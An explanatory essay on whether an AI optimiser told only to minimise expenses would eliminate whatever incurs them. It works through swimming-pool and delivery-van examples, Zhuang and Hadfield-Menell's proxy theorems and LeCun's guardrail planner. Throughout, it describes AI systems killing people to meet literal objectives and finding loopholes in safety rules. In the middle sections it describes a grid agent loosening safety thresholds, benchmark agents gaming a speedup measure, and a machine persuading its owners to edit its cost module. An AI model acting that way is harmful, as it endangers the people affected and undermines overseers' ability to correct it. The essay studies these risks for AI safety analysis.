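# Could an Optimiser Told to Minimise Expenses Eliminate Whatever Incurs Them?

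## The argument and the terms it needs

Cost minimisation means finding the available way of doing something that has the lowest total cost. Firms, hospitals and computer programs do it every day, usually without strange results. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would happen if a very capable optimiser had no other goal. Because something that no longer exists costs nothing, the cheapest plan may be to eliminate the employees, patients, machines or activities that cost money, even though the person who asked for savings only wanted them to cost less.

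The argument is short:

1. The task is to make total expenses as small as possible, and nothing else counts.
2. Things that exist incur expenses.
3. Things that do not exist incur none.
4. So removing the things that incur expenses scores best.

Step 4 needs some conditions that the other steps leave unstated, such as that removal must not cost more than it saves, but the pattern is familiar from ordinary budgeting. Suppose a town spends £300,000 a year on its swimming pool. A new boiler and shorter hours might reduce this to £250,000. Closing the pool and selling the site would reduce it to nothing, which no boiler improvement could match because heating water always uses energy. If the treasurer's only instruction is to make pool spending as small as possible, closure is the right answer. Councils don't reason this way because they know the pool is there for people to swim in, but the argument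 concerns a choice that this knowledge does not affect.

### The terms, with a swimming pool

An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible plans and picks the one that scores best on its objective. A simple example is a program that checks every possible staff rota for the pool and returns the cheapest. The *objective* is the quantity the optimiser uses to score plans, here usually a total cost, such as the pool's yearly bill. Much of AI developed around optimisers and objectives. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls this arrangement the field's standard model, in which people define the objective "and the machine does the rest".

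In one of Russell's instances of the standard model, a problem-solving program receives a cost function and a goal criterion, which tests whether the job is done. The program looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that passes the test. A route planner, for example, looks for the lowest-cost way to reach a destination. If it had no destination, the lowest-cost option would be to stay at home. An instruction that mentions only expenses is likewise a planning problem without a goal criterion.

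*Literal pursuit* means choosing whatever plan scores best on the objective as written, giving no weight to what its author meant. A treasurer who is told in a memo to make the bill as small as possible, and therefore shuts the pool, is pursuing the memo literally.

A *cost bearer* is anything whose existence or activity adds to the cost in question, such as the lifeguard, the boiler or the Tuesday swimming lesson. This differs a little from everyday use, in which the person who bears a cost is the one who pays it. Here the lifeguard is a cost bearer because the lifeguard's wage adds to the bill. *Elimination* means lowering a cost by removing the cost bearer rather than running it more cheaply, so dismissing the lifeguard is elimination and agreeing a lower wage is not.

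Two more terms describe what might stop the process. A *cost floor* is a value, usually zero, below which the counted cost cannot fall. Once the pool has closed and its last bill is paid, the treasurer can save nothing more on it. A *side constraint* is a condition that every plan must meet, no matter how much breaking it would save. It may concern outcomes ("the pool opens six days a week") or actions ("no dismissals without notice").

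### How the argument reached AI

Stories about wishes that come true in the wrong way are very old. In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the risks of advanced AI, points to genies and King Midas, and gives the 1947 story *With Folded Hands* as an early example involving machines.

The version in which the wish is to minimise some quantity seems to have come from moral philosophy. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that a very powerful machine whose final goal was to minimise human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill everyone. They credited the point to a 1958 paper by the philosopher R. N. Smart and to the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduces the textbook passage. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research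 Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI and was also Muehlhauser and Helm's affiliation. The slogan "no humans, no suffering" leaves out a step in the reasoning. Russell and Norvig wrote that people would find a way to suffer even in paradise, so improving their circumstances never brings the total to zero, as with the boiler. Because the objective in their example adds up suffering over time, every further day of human life makes the score worse, so the best plan is to end the human race as soon as possible.

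Muehlhauser and Helm called the kind of machine the argument concerns a "superoptimizer", meaning one that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They avoided the word "intelligence" because people associate it with modesty, honesty and other good qualities. They compared the machine to a genie with two properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower lets it reach its goals by efficient methods that confound human expectations. Literalness means that it recognises only precise specifications and acts in ways that offend common sense.

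The general phenomenon is usually called *perverse instantiation*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines it as an AI finding a way of satisfying its final goal that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". The best-known example is the goal of making people smile, which John Danaher describes in a commentary on the book published the same year by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile is quicker and easier than telling jokes. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

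Nobody is eliminated in that example. Elimination is one kind of perverse instantiation, and it is the kind to look for when the objective is to lower a quantity that people or their activities produce. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* describes an AI with the goal of reducing maternal mortality that sterilises all men, because without pregnancies there are no deaths in childbirth.

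Wolf-Brenner's main purpose, though, is to criticise Bostrom's definition for relying on a vague notion of intention. People have a machine search for a solution because they do not know one, so they can hardly have intended the one it finds. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did not intend its 37th move in the second game, yet no one thinks the move perverse. The complaint is fair, especially for budgets, because anyone who asks for savings hopes to hear of some they had not thought of. A better test is whether the author of the goal would reject the plan on seeing it. A council would welcome an unforeseen way to heat the water for half the price, but it would reject the closure.

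Elon Musk soon gave a popular version of the elimination argument. In October 2014, he told an audience in San Francisco to imagine a self-improving program for deleting spam e-mail that decides the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of its source, humans (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*).

The cancer example is from Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. In the example, nobody can list the steps to a cure, so the designers specify only the goal and leave the system to find the means. To choose between strategies, the system has to weigh how much cancer remains, how quickly the result comes and how likely success is. For instance, one line of research might be very likely to cure half of all cancers, while another is moderately likely to cure 90 per cent.

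Those are sensible criteria, and a health ministry might well write them down. Alexander argues that hacking into a nuclear base and launching all of its missiles to kill everyone in the world does better on all of them than medicine does. It reduces cancer to zero, where drugs might cure only some of it, it works at once, and missiles can be relied on to work, while a new drug may not. The cost bearers here are the patients and everybody who might become one, and none of the three criteria includes keeping them alive.

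The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours told a slower version, which Jeff Kaufman collected in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017). A drug company's algorithms have the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. They propose a compound that prevents cancer very well, and after some years nearly everyone takes it. Then a molecular clock inside the compound releases a poison. The algorithms found that the surest way to drive cancer rates to zero was to kill people before they grew old enough to develop cancer, and added the real medicine so that people would take the drug.

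Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* that Russell later gave an example about carbon dioxide on BBC Radio 4, around the time the book *Human Compatible* came out in 2019. In the example, a climate system is given the task of returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and the easiest way to do that is to get rid of people. If its makers forbid killing, the system might persuade people to have fewer children and reach the same end more slowly.

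Kaufman's collection also contains cases that look similar but work differently. Bostrom's paperclip maker, which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and Muehlhauser's machine for calculating digits of pi both try to increase a quantity rather than reduce one. People die in these stories because they occupy useful matter or might switch the machine off. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) illustrates the second motive bluntly: wiping out humanity might be the most efficient way to prevent its opposition, much as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one. An expense minimiser could have that motive too, but the argument about expenses does not depend on it, because the lifeguard who never objects to anything still draws a wage.

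### Best score and actual behaviour

All these examples involve two claims, which writers often merge. The first is that elimination scores best on the objective, and the second is that a real system with that objective would carry it out.

Anyone given the objective and a list of available plans can check the claim about scores by comparing the plans, but the result depends on which plans are on the list. Alexander observes that an AI with no more than ordinary human abilities, told to cure cancer, has no better option than the ones people have, such as becoming a doctor or going into pharmaceutical research. A plan to launch missiles is ranked only if the system could carry it out. Similarly, the treasurer can close the pool, while a lifeguard who receives the same memo can at most turn down the heating.

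The claim about behaviour depends on several further conditions. The finished system must actually search for the best-scoring plan, and its objective must be the one its designers wrote. It must find the eliminating plan, be able to execute it, and not be stopped by a side constraint or a supervisor. Arithmetic cannot establish these conditions, because they depend on the particular machine and the people around it. Training does not guarantee them either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still lists mis-specified objectives, "like the sorcerer's apprentice", among the reasons for concern, but it adds that a system may behave very differently in use than in training. Such a system might fail to pursue even a badly written objective.

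Russell and Norvig's textbook makes only the first claim, about the *optimal* decision for a system with a certain utility function. Musk's spam filter story is about what a program would do, and Kaufman is dissatisfied with stories of that kind. Kaufman had never seen an example that made him think "yes, I see how that could happen", and found that each one left the listener an obvious chance to ask why one wouldn't just do something else. That objection is reasonable for the drug with the molecular clock, but it doesn't change the fact that a dead population has a lower cancer rate than a living one.

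### Who holds what

Muehlhauser and Helm accept both claims for a machine that is powerful enough and reads its goal literally. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replies that engineers build machines to minimise costs, which cannot fall below zero, so minimising them cannot run out of control unless the designer is "really stupid". In the exchange reprinted as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he adds that the danger would require people clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

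People who trust safeguards would add side constraints, such as a rule against killing anyone. Alexander expects a powerful optimiser to find loopholes in any such rule, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts the same for a safety goal that conflicts with the main one.

Richard Loosemore objects that the problem of literal pursuit assumes a style of AI that nobody has to build, while Bostrom holds that a machine could fully understand what its programmers meant and still have a different goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker sees no reason why intelligence should come with any wish to depose or massacre people. Russell thinks the mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective at all, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from people's behaviour.

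## The case that a literal cost minimiser prefers to have nothing left to pay for

The treasurer could close the swimming pool only because the memo left open whether there would be a pool. If the council had already decided to have one, the treasurer would have been choosing between boilers. Most of the argument about expenses depends on whether the existence of the thing that incurs them is still open or already fixed, a distinction that a little notation makes exact.

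Let *N* be the set of cost bearers and *c*ᵢ the cost of cost bearer *i*, always greater than zero. The total cost is

*C*(*N*) = Σ *c*ᵢ, summed over every *i* in *N*.

When *N* is fixed, the optimiser can lower the total only by lowering the individual costs, each of which has a lowest achievable value above zero. If the optimiser can change *N*, removing any member lowers the total by that member's whole cost. The total is zero for an empty set and positive for every other set, so the empty set is the only minimum.

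Real costs don't add up this neatly, because two vans may share a garage, but the argument needs only a weaker condition. *Submodular problems* (2010) calls a function *f* of sets monotone if *f*(*S*) ≤ *f*(*T*) whenever *S* is a subset of *T*. For costs, this means that removing things never raises the total. The empty set is a subset of every set, so if the cost is monotone, no collection of things costs less than having nothing.

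Some cost bearers violate this condition because they save more than they cost. Suppose a mechanic earns £80 a day and takes £10 a day off the upkeep of each of ten vans. Dismissing the mechanic alone would raise the total by £20 a day. But once three vans have gone, the mechanic saves only £70 a day on the other seven, so dismissing the mechanic lowers the total by £10 a day. The minimum is still the empty set, although the optimiser removes the first few vans before it dismisses the mechanic.

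The empty set here means that nothing is left in the sum, though the things it counted may still exist. A van leaves *N* whether the firm crushes it or gives it to a neighbour, and a literal optimiser gives it away if that is cheaper. Similarly, a hospital could remove patients from its budget by transferring them to another hospital. The cancer examples are more alarming because their total covers every patient everywhere, so patients can't be moved to another budget.

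### Ten vans

A delivery firm spends £100 a day on each of its ten vans, or £365,000 a year in total. Better routes and cheaper insurance cut that by 15 per cent, to £310,250. Scrapping all ten vans costs £20,000, at £2,000 each, after which the firm has nothing to pay.

Scrapping the vans is cheaper than running them as they are over any horizon beyond 20 days, since £2,000 is 20 days' upkeep. Careful saving brings upkeep down to £85 a day, which moves the break-even point to about 23 and a half days. The calculation is the same for every van, so if scrapping one saves money, scrapping all of them does too.

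Now suppose that each van brings in £150 a day and that the savings do not affect this income.

| Plan | Cost over a year | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ten vans, change nothing | £365,000 | £547,500 | £182,500 |
| Keep ten vans, save 15 per cent | £310,250 | £547,500 | £237,250 |
| Scrap nine vans, keep one unchanged | £54,500 | £54,750 | £250 |
| Scrap all ten | £20,000 | £0 | −£20,000 |

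Keeping the vans is easily the best plan for profit, while scrapping them is the best plan for cost by an even larger margin. Careful saving is better than changing nothing on both measures, so a manager who had only seen the program choose between those two plans could not tell which objective it had.

### What has to be true

The conclusion that elimination scores best, and that an optimiser will therefore carry it out, needs five premises:

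1. Only cost counts.
2. The optimiser can change *N*.
3. Removal is cheaper than upkeep.
4. Nothing forbids removal.
5. The optimiser can find the plan and execute it.

If the objective is profit, "only cost counts" no longer holds, but the optimiser keeps only the vans that bring in enough income. Suppose a van that delivers meals to pensioners costs £100 a day to run and brings in £90. It loses £3,650 a year, which is more than the £2,000 it costs to scrap, so a profit maximiser planning a year ahead scraps it. With the 15 per cent saving, the van would cost £85 a day and the optimiser would keep it. The pensioners' meals count towards the objective only as far as somebody pays for them.

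It is harder than it looks to tell whether *N* is fixed. Route-planning software usually receives the fleet as an input, so it cannot scrap any vans. But if the cost is fuel, the cost bearers are journeys as well as vans, and a program that decides which journeys to make can leave all ten vans in the yard even though the fleet is fixed.

Whether removal is worth its price depends on how far ahead the optimiser counts costs. If a van costs £100 a day and the optimiser counts only the next two weeks, upkeep comes to £1,400 against £2,000 for scrapping, so it keeps the van. Discounting, which means giving later costs less weight, has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a day, paying £100 a day for ever is equivalent to paying £2,000 today, so keeping the van costs the same as scrapping it. The optimiser keeps the van if the rate is higher and scraps it if the rate is lower. If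 the scrapyard pays for the van, the removal cost is negative and scrapping is cheaper from the first day.

If a rule required the firm to deliver 500 parcels a day, the minimum-cost fleet would change from no vans to the cheapest set of vans that can carry them.

The premise about finding and executing the plan most separates a superintelligence from a spreadsheet. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a theory around it, studying an optimiser whose objective is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The paper compares two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective would do all it could to bring about whatever that objective scores highly, and the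 result might look nothing like the world as we know it. In the paper's model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that the objective of a very capable optimiser must carry an enormous amount of information about what people want before its best plan is safe. Identifying one good outcome is not enough, because that outcome may be unattainable, and the objective must then identify another, and perhaps millions more. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except perhaps those in the same known group. This is a strong assumption, because people who dislike one kind of disaster usually dislike similar ones. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to later work.

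The paper's other main result is more encouraging. If the optimiser may depart only a limited way from harmless behaviour, some objectives containing very little information still lead to better outcomes than acting on no information at all. In the van example, a program that can adjust only routes and tyre pressures finds some of the 15 per cent saving without sending any vans to the scrapyard, even though its objective is as bad as before.

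Executing a plan also takes some means of acting on the world. Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) treats this as nearly all that matters. In Lanier's example of small assassination drones, it makes little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm direct them, because the problem comes from the actuator, the interface to the physical world. This seems partly right for the vans. A program that only prints recommendations is much safer than one that can send orders to the scrapyard. But the objective matters too, because a program with access to the scrapyard and a profit objective would leave most of the vans alone.

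An optimiser also won't necessarily find the plan. *InferenceBench* (2026) gives AI agents two hours to speed up the software that runs a language model. The agents knew many of the relevant techniques but searched very little. Nearly all of them chose vLLM as the serving program. In 31 per cent of runs they tried only its default launch settings, in 61 per cent they tried one alternative set, and in only 2 per cent did they try three or more. They got something familiar working and spent the rest of the time checking or repairing it. An agent like that, told to cut the fleet's costs, might renegotiate the insurance and stop. But this limited search isn't a reliable safeguard, because the result covers particular agents on one task and developers are trying to make agents search better.

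### Averages, rates and doing nothing

So far the objective has been a total. Many real targets are averages or rates, and these favour different plans.

Suppose nine of the vans cost £101 a day each and the tenth costs £91, so the total is still £1,000 a day and the average is £100. Scrapping the nine more expensive vans lowers the average to £91, the lowest any fleet can reach, so an optimiser that minimises average upkeep keeps only the cheapest van. It doesn't scrap that van too, because an empty fleet has no average. Scrapping the nine vans costs £18,000, and if that sum also counts towards the average, it is divided by just one van. The plan then pays off only over a horizon of more than 2,000 days, about five and a half years, compared with 20 days when the optimiser minimises total cost.

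A rate such as cost per parcel is undefined when there are no parcels, because calculating it means dividing by zero. A van that costs £100 a day and carries 80 parcels has a cost of £1.25 per parcel, but a firm that delivers nothing has no cost per parcel at all. The optimiser's choice then depends on how the code handles undefined scores, which the manager may never have looked at. If the program discards plans with an undefined score, the firm stays open. If it records a missing value as zero, closing the firm gets the lowest score and the optimiser chooses it.

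An optimiser can also game a rate without eliminating anything. A firm can lower its cost per parcel by refusing addresses in the hills, or by splitting one order into five boxes. *InferenceBench* measured speedup, a rate with no upper limit, and the pressure to raise it sometimes led agents to build servers that satisfied the measurement instead of doing the intended job. This isn't elimination, but the cause is similar, because avoiding the intended work was the easiest way to get a good score.

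Finally, an objective may count only the optimiser's own spending. If the fleet program is charged for the orders it issues while the depot pays for upkeep, scrapping the vans adds £20,000 to the program's bill and saves it nothing. Issuing no orders costs nothing, so the best plan is to do nothing, which leaves the vans in place but without maintenance.

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a do-nothing solution in detail. They were training simulated pedestrians, of the kind that fill the streets in video games, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. People tend to walk in a way that saves energy, so it was natural to score each walker on the energy it used. For every kilogram of body weight, a walker moving at *v* metres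 per second uses

2.23 + 1.26*v*² joules per second.

The first term is the energy used to stay alive and the second is the energy used to move. On a given straight path, the total is lowest at √(2.23/1.26), or about 1.33 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. The total stops growing when the walker reaches its destination or time runs out. Walking ten metres at the best speed uses about 33.5 joules per kilogram. Standing still uses 2.23 joules per kilogram each second and passes 33.5 after about 15 seconds, so walking uses less energy if the time limit is longer than that.

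Discounting can reverse the result. At a discount factor of 0.99, which is typical in reinforcement learning, each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. The effort of walking counts immediately, while the penalty for never arriving comes at the end, when it hardly counts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that at a discount factor of about 0.99 the best speed was zero. At other settings it was between zero and the natural pace, depending on the distance. Discounting kept the vans on the road because the expense of removing them came first, but it favours standing still here because the effort of walking comes first.

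Walkers could also end up standing still when walking was the better plan. Early in training, a walker moves at random and rarely arrives, so it accumulates penalties for both time and movement. It has not yet learned that arriving would end the penalties, but slowing down reduces them immediately, so it slows until it stops.

The repair was to add a reward for every metre of progress towards the goal. When the reward exceeds about 1.68 joules per kilogram per metre, walking at the natural pace scores better than standing still. At twice that rate, the reward equals the energy used per metre at that pace. A walker then scores zero at every step at the natural pace and less than zero at any other speed, so discounting no longer changes which speed is best. This is a small-scale version of the profit objective. Practitioners seem to know that they need something like it. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton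 and colleagues (2022) noted in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* that all existing work on such crowds included some positive reward linked to reaching the goal.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), from the discussion that followed Lanier's essay, gives the best-known general statement of the problem. It considers a system that optimises over *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

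The fleet's cost depends on how many vans there are and what each of them uses. It doesn't include the number of parcels delivered or drivers employed, and scrapping the vans sends both to zero. The colour of the vans is also missing from the objective, but minimising cost doesn't favour either colour if red paint costs the same as white. Missing variables therefore often go to extremes, but not always. A missing variable does so when changing it improves the score, or when it depends on something else whose change improves the score.

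Marklund and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and its score depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout, which was not in the score.

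*dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes Russell's statement and replies that it is not immediately obvious. The statement is likely to be true when an optimiser pushes some quantity as high or as low as it will go, to unusual values, but might not be if the quantity only has to take a plausible value. The doubt is reasonable, since "spend about £1,000 a day" is a milder instruction than "spend as little as possible". But, as the post's title indicates, keeping a quantity steady can also be an extreme demand. An optimiser told to make the fleet's spending vary as little as possible around £1,000 has a reason to get rid of customers, because their orders vary from week to week.

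### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Russell's remark leaves open when the damage occurs and how bad it gets. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answer both questions for a simple model of a person and a robot.

The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, each of which the person values. The person's utility *U* measures how good the state is for them. It is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so the model allows only states *s* with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a constraint function and not the total cost from earlier. *C* is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up resources. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *b*ᵢ.

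The robot receives a proxy objective that mentions only *J* of the *L* attributes. It changes the world gradually, staying within the constraint, and in the long run it pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

Their Theorem 1 says that if the world settles into some final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its floor in that state. If some unmentioned attribute *k* were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some resources, because *C* increases with every attribute. Those resources could then be used to raise a mentioned attribute *j*. The proxy depends on *j* but not on *k*, so it would go up, which means the supposed final state was not the best one.

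Suppose an expense minimiser's objective mentions money saved but not deliveries or jobs. Any delivery above the minimum uses money that could have been saved. If the minimum is zero, the optimiser ends up making no deliveries, which again leaves nothing to pay for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are careful about how little this establishes. The state with everything at its floor "may not even be suboptimal", and the process may never settle at all. If the floor under wages is a decent wage, then driving wages to the floor is no catastrophe. So Theorem 2 asks when harm is guaranteed. It has two conditions:

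- For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as *u* is compact, which here means that it has no missing edge and does not stretch off to infinity. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor, so that things get bad enough before it stops falling.

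When both conditions hold, optimising any proxy that leaves something out for long enough brings utility down to *u* or lower, for whatever *u* you choose, provided the floor is low enough. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose utility is the sum of the attributes, and resources limit that same sum. The robot can then keep moving units from one attribute to another for ever without making the person worse off. The set of good states is unbounded in this case, and an incomplete proxy need not do harm. This is normally ruled out because the tenth unit of something is worth less than the first, or takes more resources to produce.

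The paper's example is a website that recommends content, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy for utility includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

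For example, suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares add up to 100, and utility is 16. The system then shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the two attributes in the proxy. When all four reach 5, utility is 20, the highest possible. The proxy can still rise, so the system continues. When revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two fall to 1, utility is back to 16. The last shift raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each, which adds 0.14 to the proxy but removes all the remaining diversity and well-being, a loss of 2. Utility ends at about 14.1, lower than at the start.

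This describes a savings programme better than the bare sum over *N* does. The first cuts help, which is why people ask for them, but no one can tell from the measured figure when further cuts begin to do damage.

### Two remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two solutions. One is for the robot to leave the unmentioned attributes exactly as they were. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility, since nothing else has changed. They admit that this is hard to do when the attributes are numerous and nobody has a full list. It can also leave little room for improvement. In the example above, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves only enough resources to keep the other two attributes at 1, where they already are, so the robot does no harm but can't improve anything.

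The other remedy is for the person to update the proxy at regular intervals, or to switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might greatly reduce an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, and the best guarantee against that comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it wastes no resources and reduces the unmentioned attributes only to increase the mentioned ones.

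The person can then rely on a quantity called sensitivity, which is how much utility an attribute adds for each unit of resources it uses. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements. At the start of the website example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being have a sensitivity of about 0.07, so the designers' original proxy is the right one. It stops being right when all four attributes reach 5. Someone has to notice when that happens, so the robot must change the world slowly compared with people's reactions and must not interfere with their ability to change its objective. A manager who sees the first van leave for the scrapyard can rewrite the instruction in time to save the others, but would be too late if all ten went overnight.

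Combining the remedies works better than using either alone. At each step, the proxy covers only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, everything else stays as it is, and the person then updates the pair. In the model, this is guaranteed to reach the best possible state. The example takes two rounds, the first trading revenue against diversity until both are at 5, and the second trading engagement against well-being. The combination requires all the assumptions of both remedies.

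### Which assumptions do the work

The conclusion is pessimistic partly because it assumes that the robot keeps optimising until it can improve no further. The website would have been better off if the system had stopped at any point before the figures reached 7, 7, 1 and 1.

Strong optimisation is not harmful in every model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results about proxies that differ from the true goal by some error. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, but how badly it fails depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large values of the goal. If very large errors are less common, the plans with the best proxy scores are mostly good plans, and optimising harder stays useful. As large errors become more common, optimising harder becomes useless and then harmful.

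Stopping the work seems to cut expenses more than doing it efficiently. In the van example, careful saving cuts them by 15 per cent, and giving up the deliveries cuts them by about 95 per cent. A search that stops at modest savings may well find ones that keep the deliveries going, but every plan that saves 90 per cent involves giving them up. With some other cost, where a new machine could do the same job for a tenth of the price, the largest saving might come from doing the work more efficiently.

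The most important assumption is that everything people value competes for the same resources. In the proof of Theorem 1, this is why lowering *k* makes room for more of *j*. Without it, lowering *k* gains the robot nothing. In the sum over *N*, the condition that every *c*ᵢ is greater than zero has the same role.

This claim is too strong as a description of the world. A polite driver costs no more than a rude one, so an expense minimiser has no reason to make drivers rude. Good brakes may save more money than they cost by preventing crashes, so a firm that wants only to save money would maintain them as long as it has vans. It is often possible to save money and do right by people at the same time.

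But politeness needs a driver, and brakes matter only on a van that somebody drives. Like the mechanic, they are safe only while the things they depend on remain, and those things cost money. Elimination therefore requires a weaker form of competition than the one in the model, because a valued thing need not use up resources itself if it depends on something that does and that the optimiser can remove.

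## The view that a cost floor at zero makes minimising safe

Once the delivery firm has scrapped its vans, its bill is zero and cannot fall further. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, thinks such a floor makes minimising safe. He made the claim in a tweet from October 2024 or earlier, which the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun* quotes. The tweet mocks "doomers" for warning that a machine designed to maximise utility will inevitably diverge.

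In numerical work, a quantity diverges when it heads towards infinity instead of settling on a value. LeCun is right that a floor rules this out for the cost, because if every change to a plan lowers its cost and the cost cannot fall below zero, it must settle on some value.

The floor also limits how much an optimiser can gain. The ten vans cost £365,000 a year, so no plan can save more than that annually, and a scheme that costs £400,000 a year isn't worth it. Long shots are worth little too, since a one-in-a-million chance of saving the whole sum is worth about 37p. If the score had no limit, a large enough prize could make the same long shot worth more than any certain gain. Some of the best-known stories about runaway machines, including the paperclip maker, depend on a score that can always rise, so LeCun's reply does weaken them.

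### LeCun's planner

LeCun also uses "cost" to mean something other than an expense, which makes the reply better than the tweet suggests. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) describes a machine that plans by minimising. One module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the resulting states. A cost module scores the predictions, and the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest score. LeCun notes that this is the same as model predictive control, an established engineering method.

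The score has two parts. The task objective measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are terms for safety that nothing can alter, and the planner applies them to every state along the way. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the predicted states, then

total cost = task(*s*ₙ) + guardrail(*s*₁) + … + guardrail(*s*ₙ).

In LeCun's example of a trip from an office at New York University to Paris, the task cost is the distance to Paris. A higher level of the planner breaks the trip into stages such as getting to the airport, and a lower level works out how to reach the street and find a taxi, with guardrails at each level. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun likewise describes planning as specifying a target state and searching for the interventions that lead to it.

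In this design, the cost is zero when the traveller is in Paris. Eliminating the traveller would not reduce it, because a traveller who no longer exists is not in Paris. Similarly, if the council's treasurer had to minimise the difference between the current swimming pool and the one the council wants, closing the pool would increase that difference. Expenses, however, fall to zero when nothing is left to incur them. LeCun's planner is therefore a good answer to the argument about expenses only if the designer can describe the goal and includes it in the cost.

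The guardrails are meant to cover what the goal leaves out. Suppose a robot has to reach a door 10 metres away, and its task cost is the number of metres left. A guardrail adds 2 for every second the robot spends within arm's length of a person, and the only route passes someone for three seconds. Staying put costs 10 and crossing costs 6, so the robot crosses. If the guardrail added 4 a second, crossing would cost 12 and the robot would stay put.

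A guardrail of this sort is a penalty, since the robot can choose to incur it. In a statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs real world real intelligence*, AMI Labs instead describes planning "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like a side constraint. In LeCun's lecture, the planner minimises the guardrail terms together with the task term, so how safe they are depends on their size as well as their wording.

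In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun told Russell that the behaviours Russell feared were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". This is plainly true for the vans. A charge of £1,000 for each undelivered parcel would make an idle day cost £500,000 if 500 parcels were due, so the vans would stay.

He also listed backups in case the terms failed. People could switch the machine off, attack it physically, build a second machine solely to neutralise it, or add new terms when it misbehaved in a way nobody had foreseen. Adding terms fits badly with LeCun's later design, in which neither learning nor outside modification must be able to change the built-in part of the cost module. Perhaps LeCun only means that the machine and intruders must not be able to change it. But then a clever machine might persuade the module's owners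 to edit it, while preventing all edits would leave its mistakes in place.

### What a floor leaves open

A floor limits how low expenses can go, but eliminating everything that incurs them may be one way to reach it. This is true wherever the floor is. If the van firm owes £50 a day in rent whatever it does, its cost can't fall below £50, but scrapping the vans is still the cheapest plan.

It also makes no difference that the machine minimises instead of maximising, because a cost can be treated as a negative reward. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun's 2022 paper on this design, calls a cost "a negative reward" in a passage quoted by another LessWrong post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*. A daily bill of £1,000 is then a reward of −1,000. If the cost can't fall below zero, the reward can't rise above zero, so the engineers' machine is a utility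 maximiser with bounded utility.

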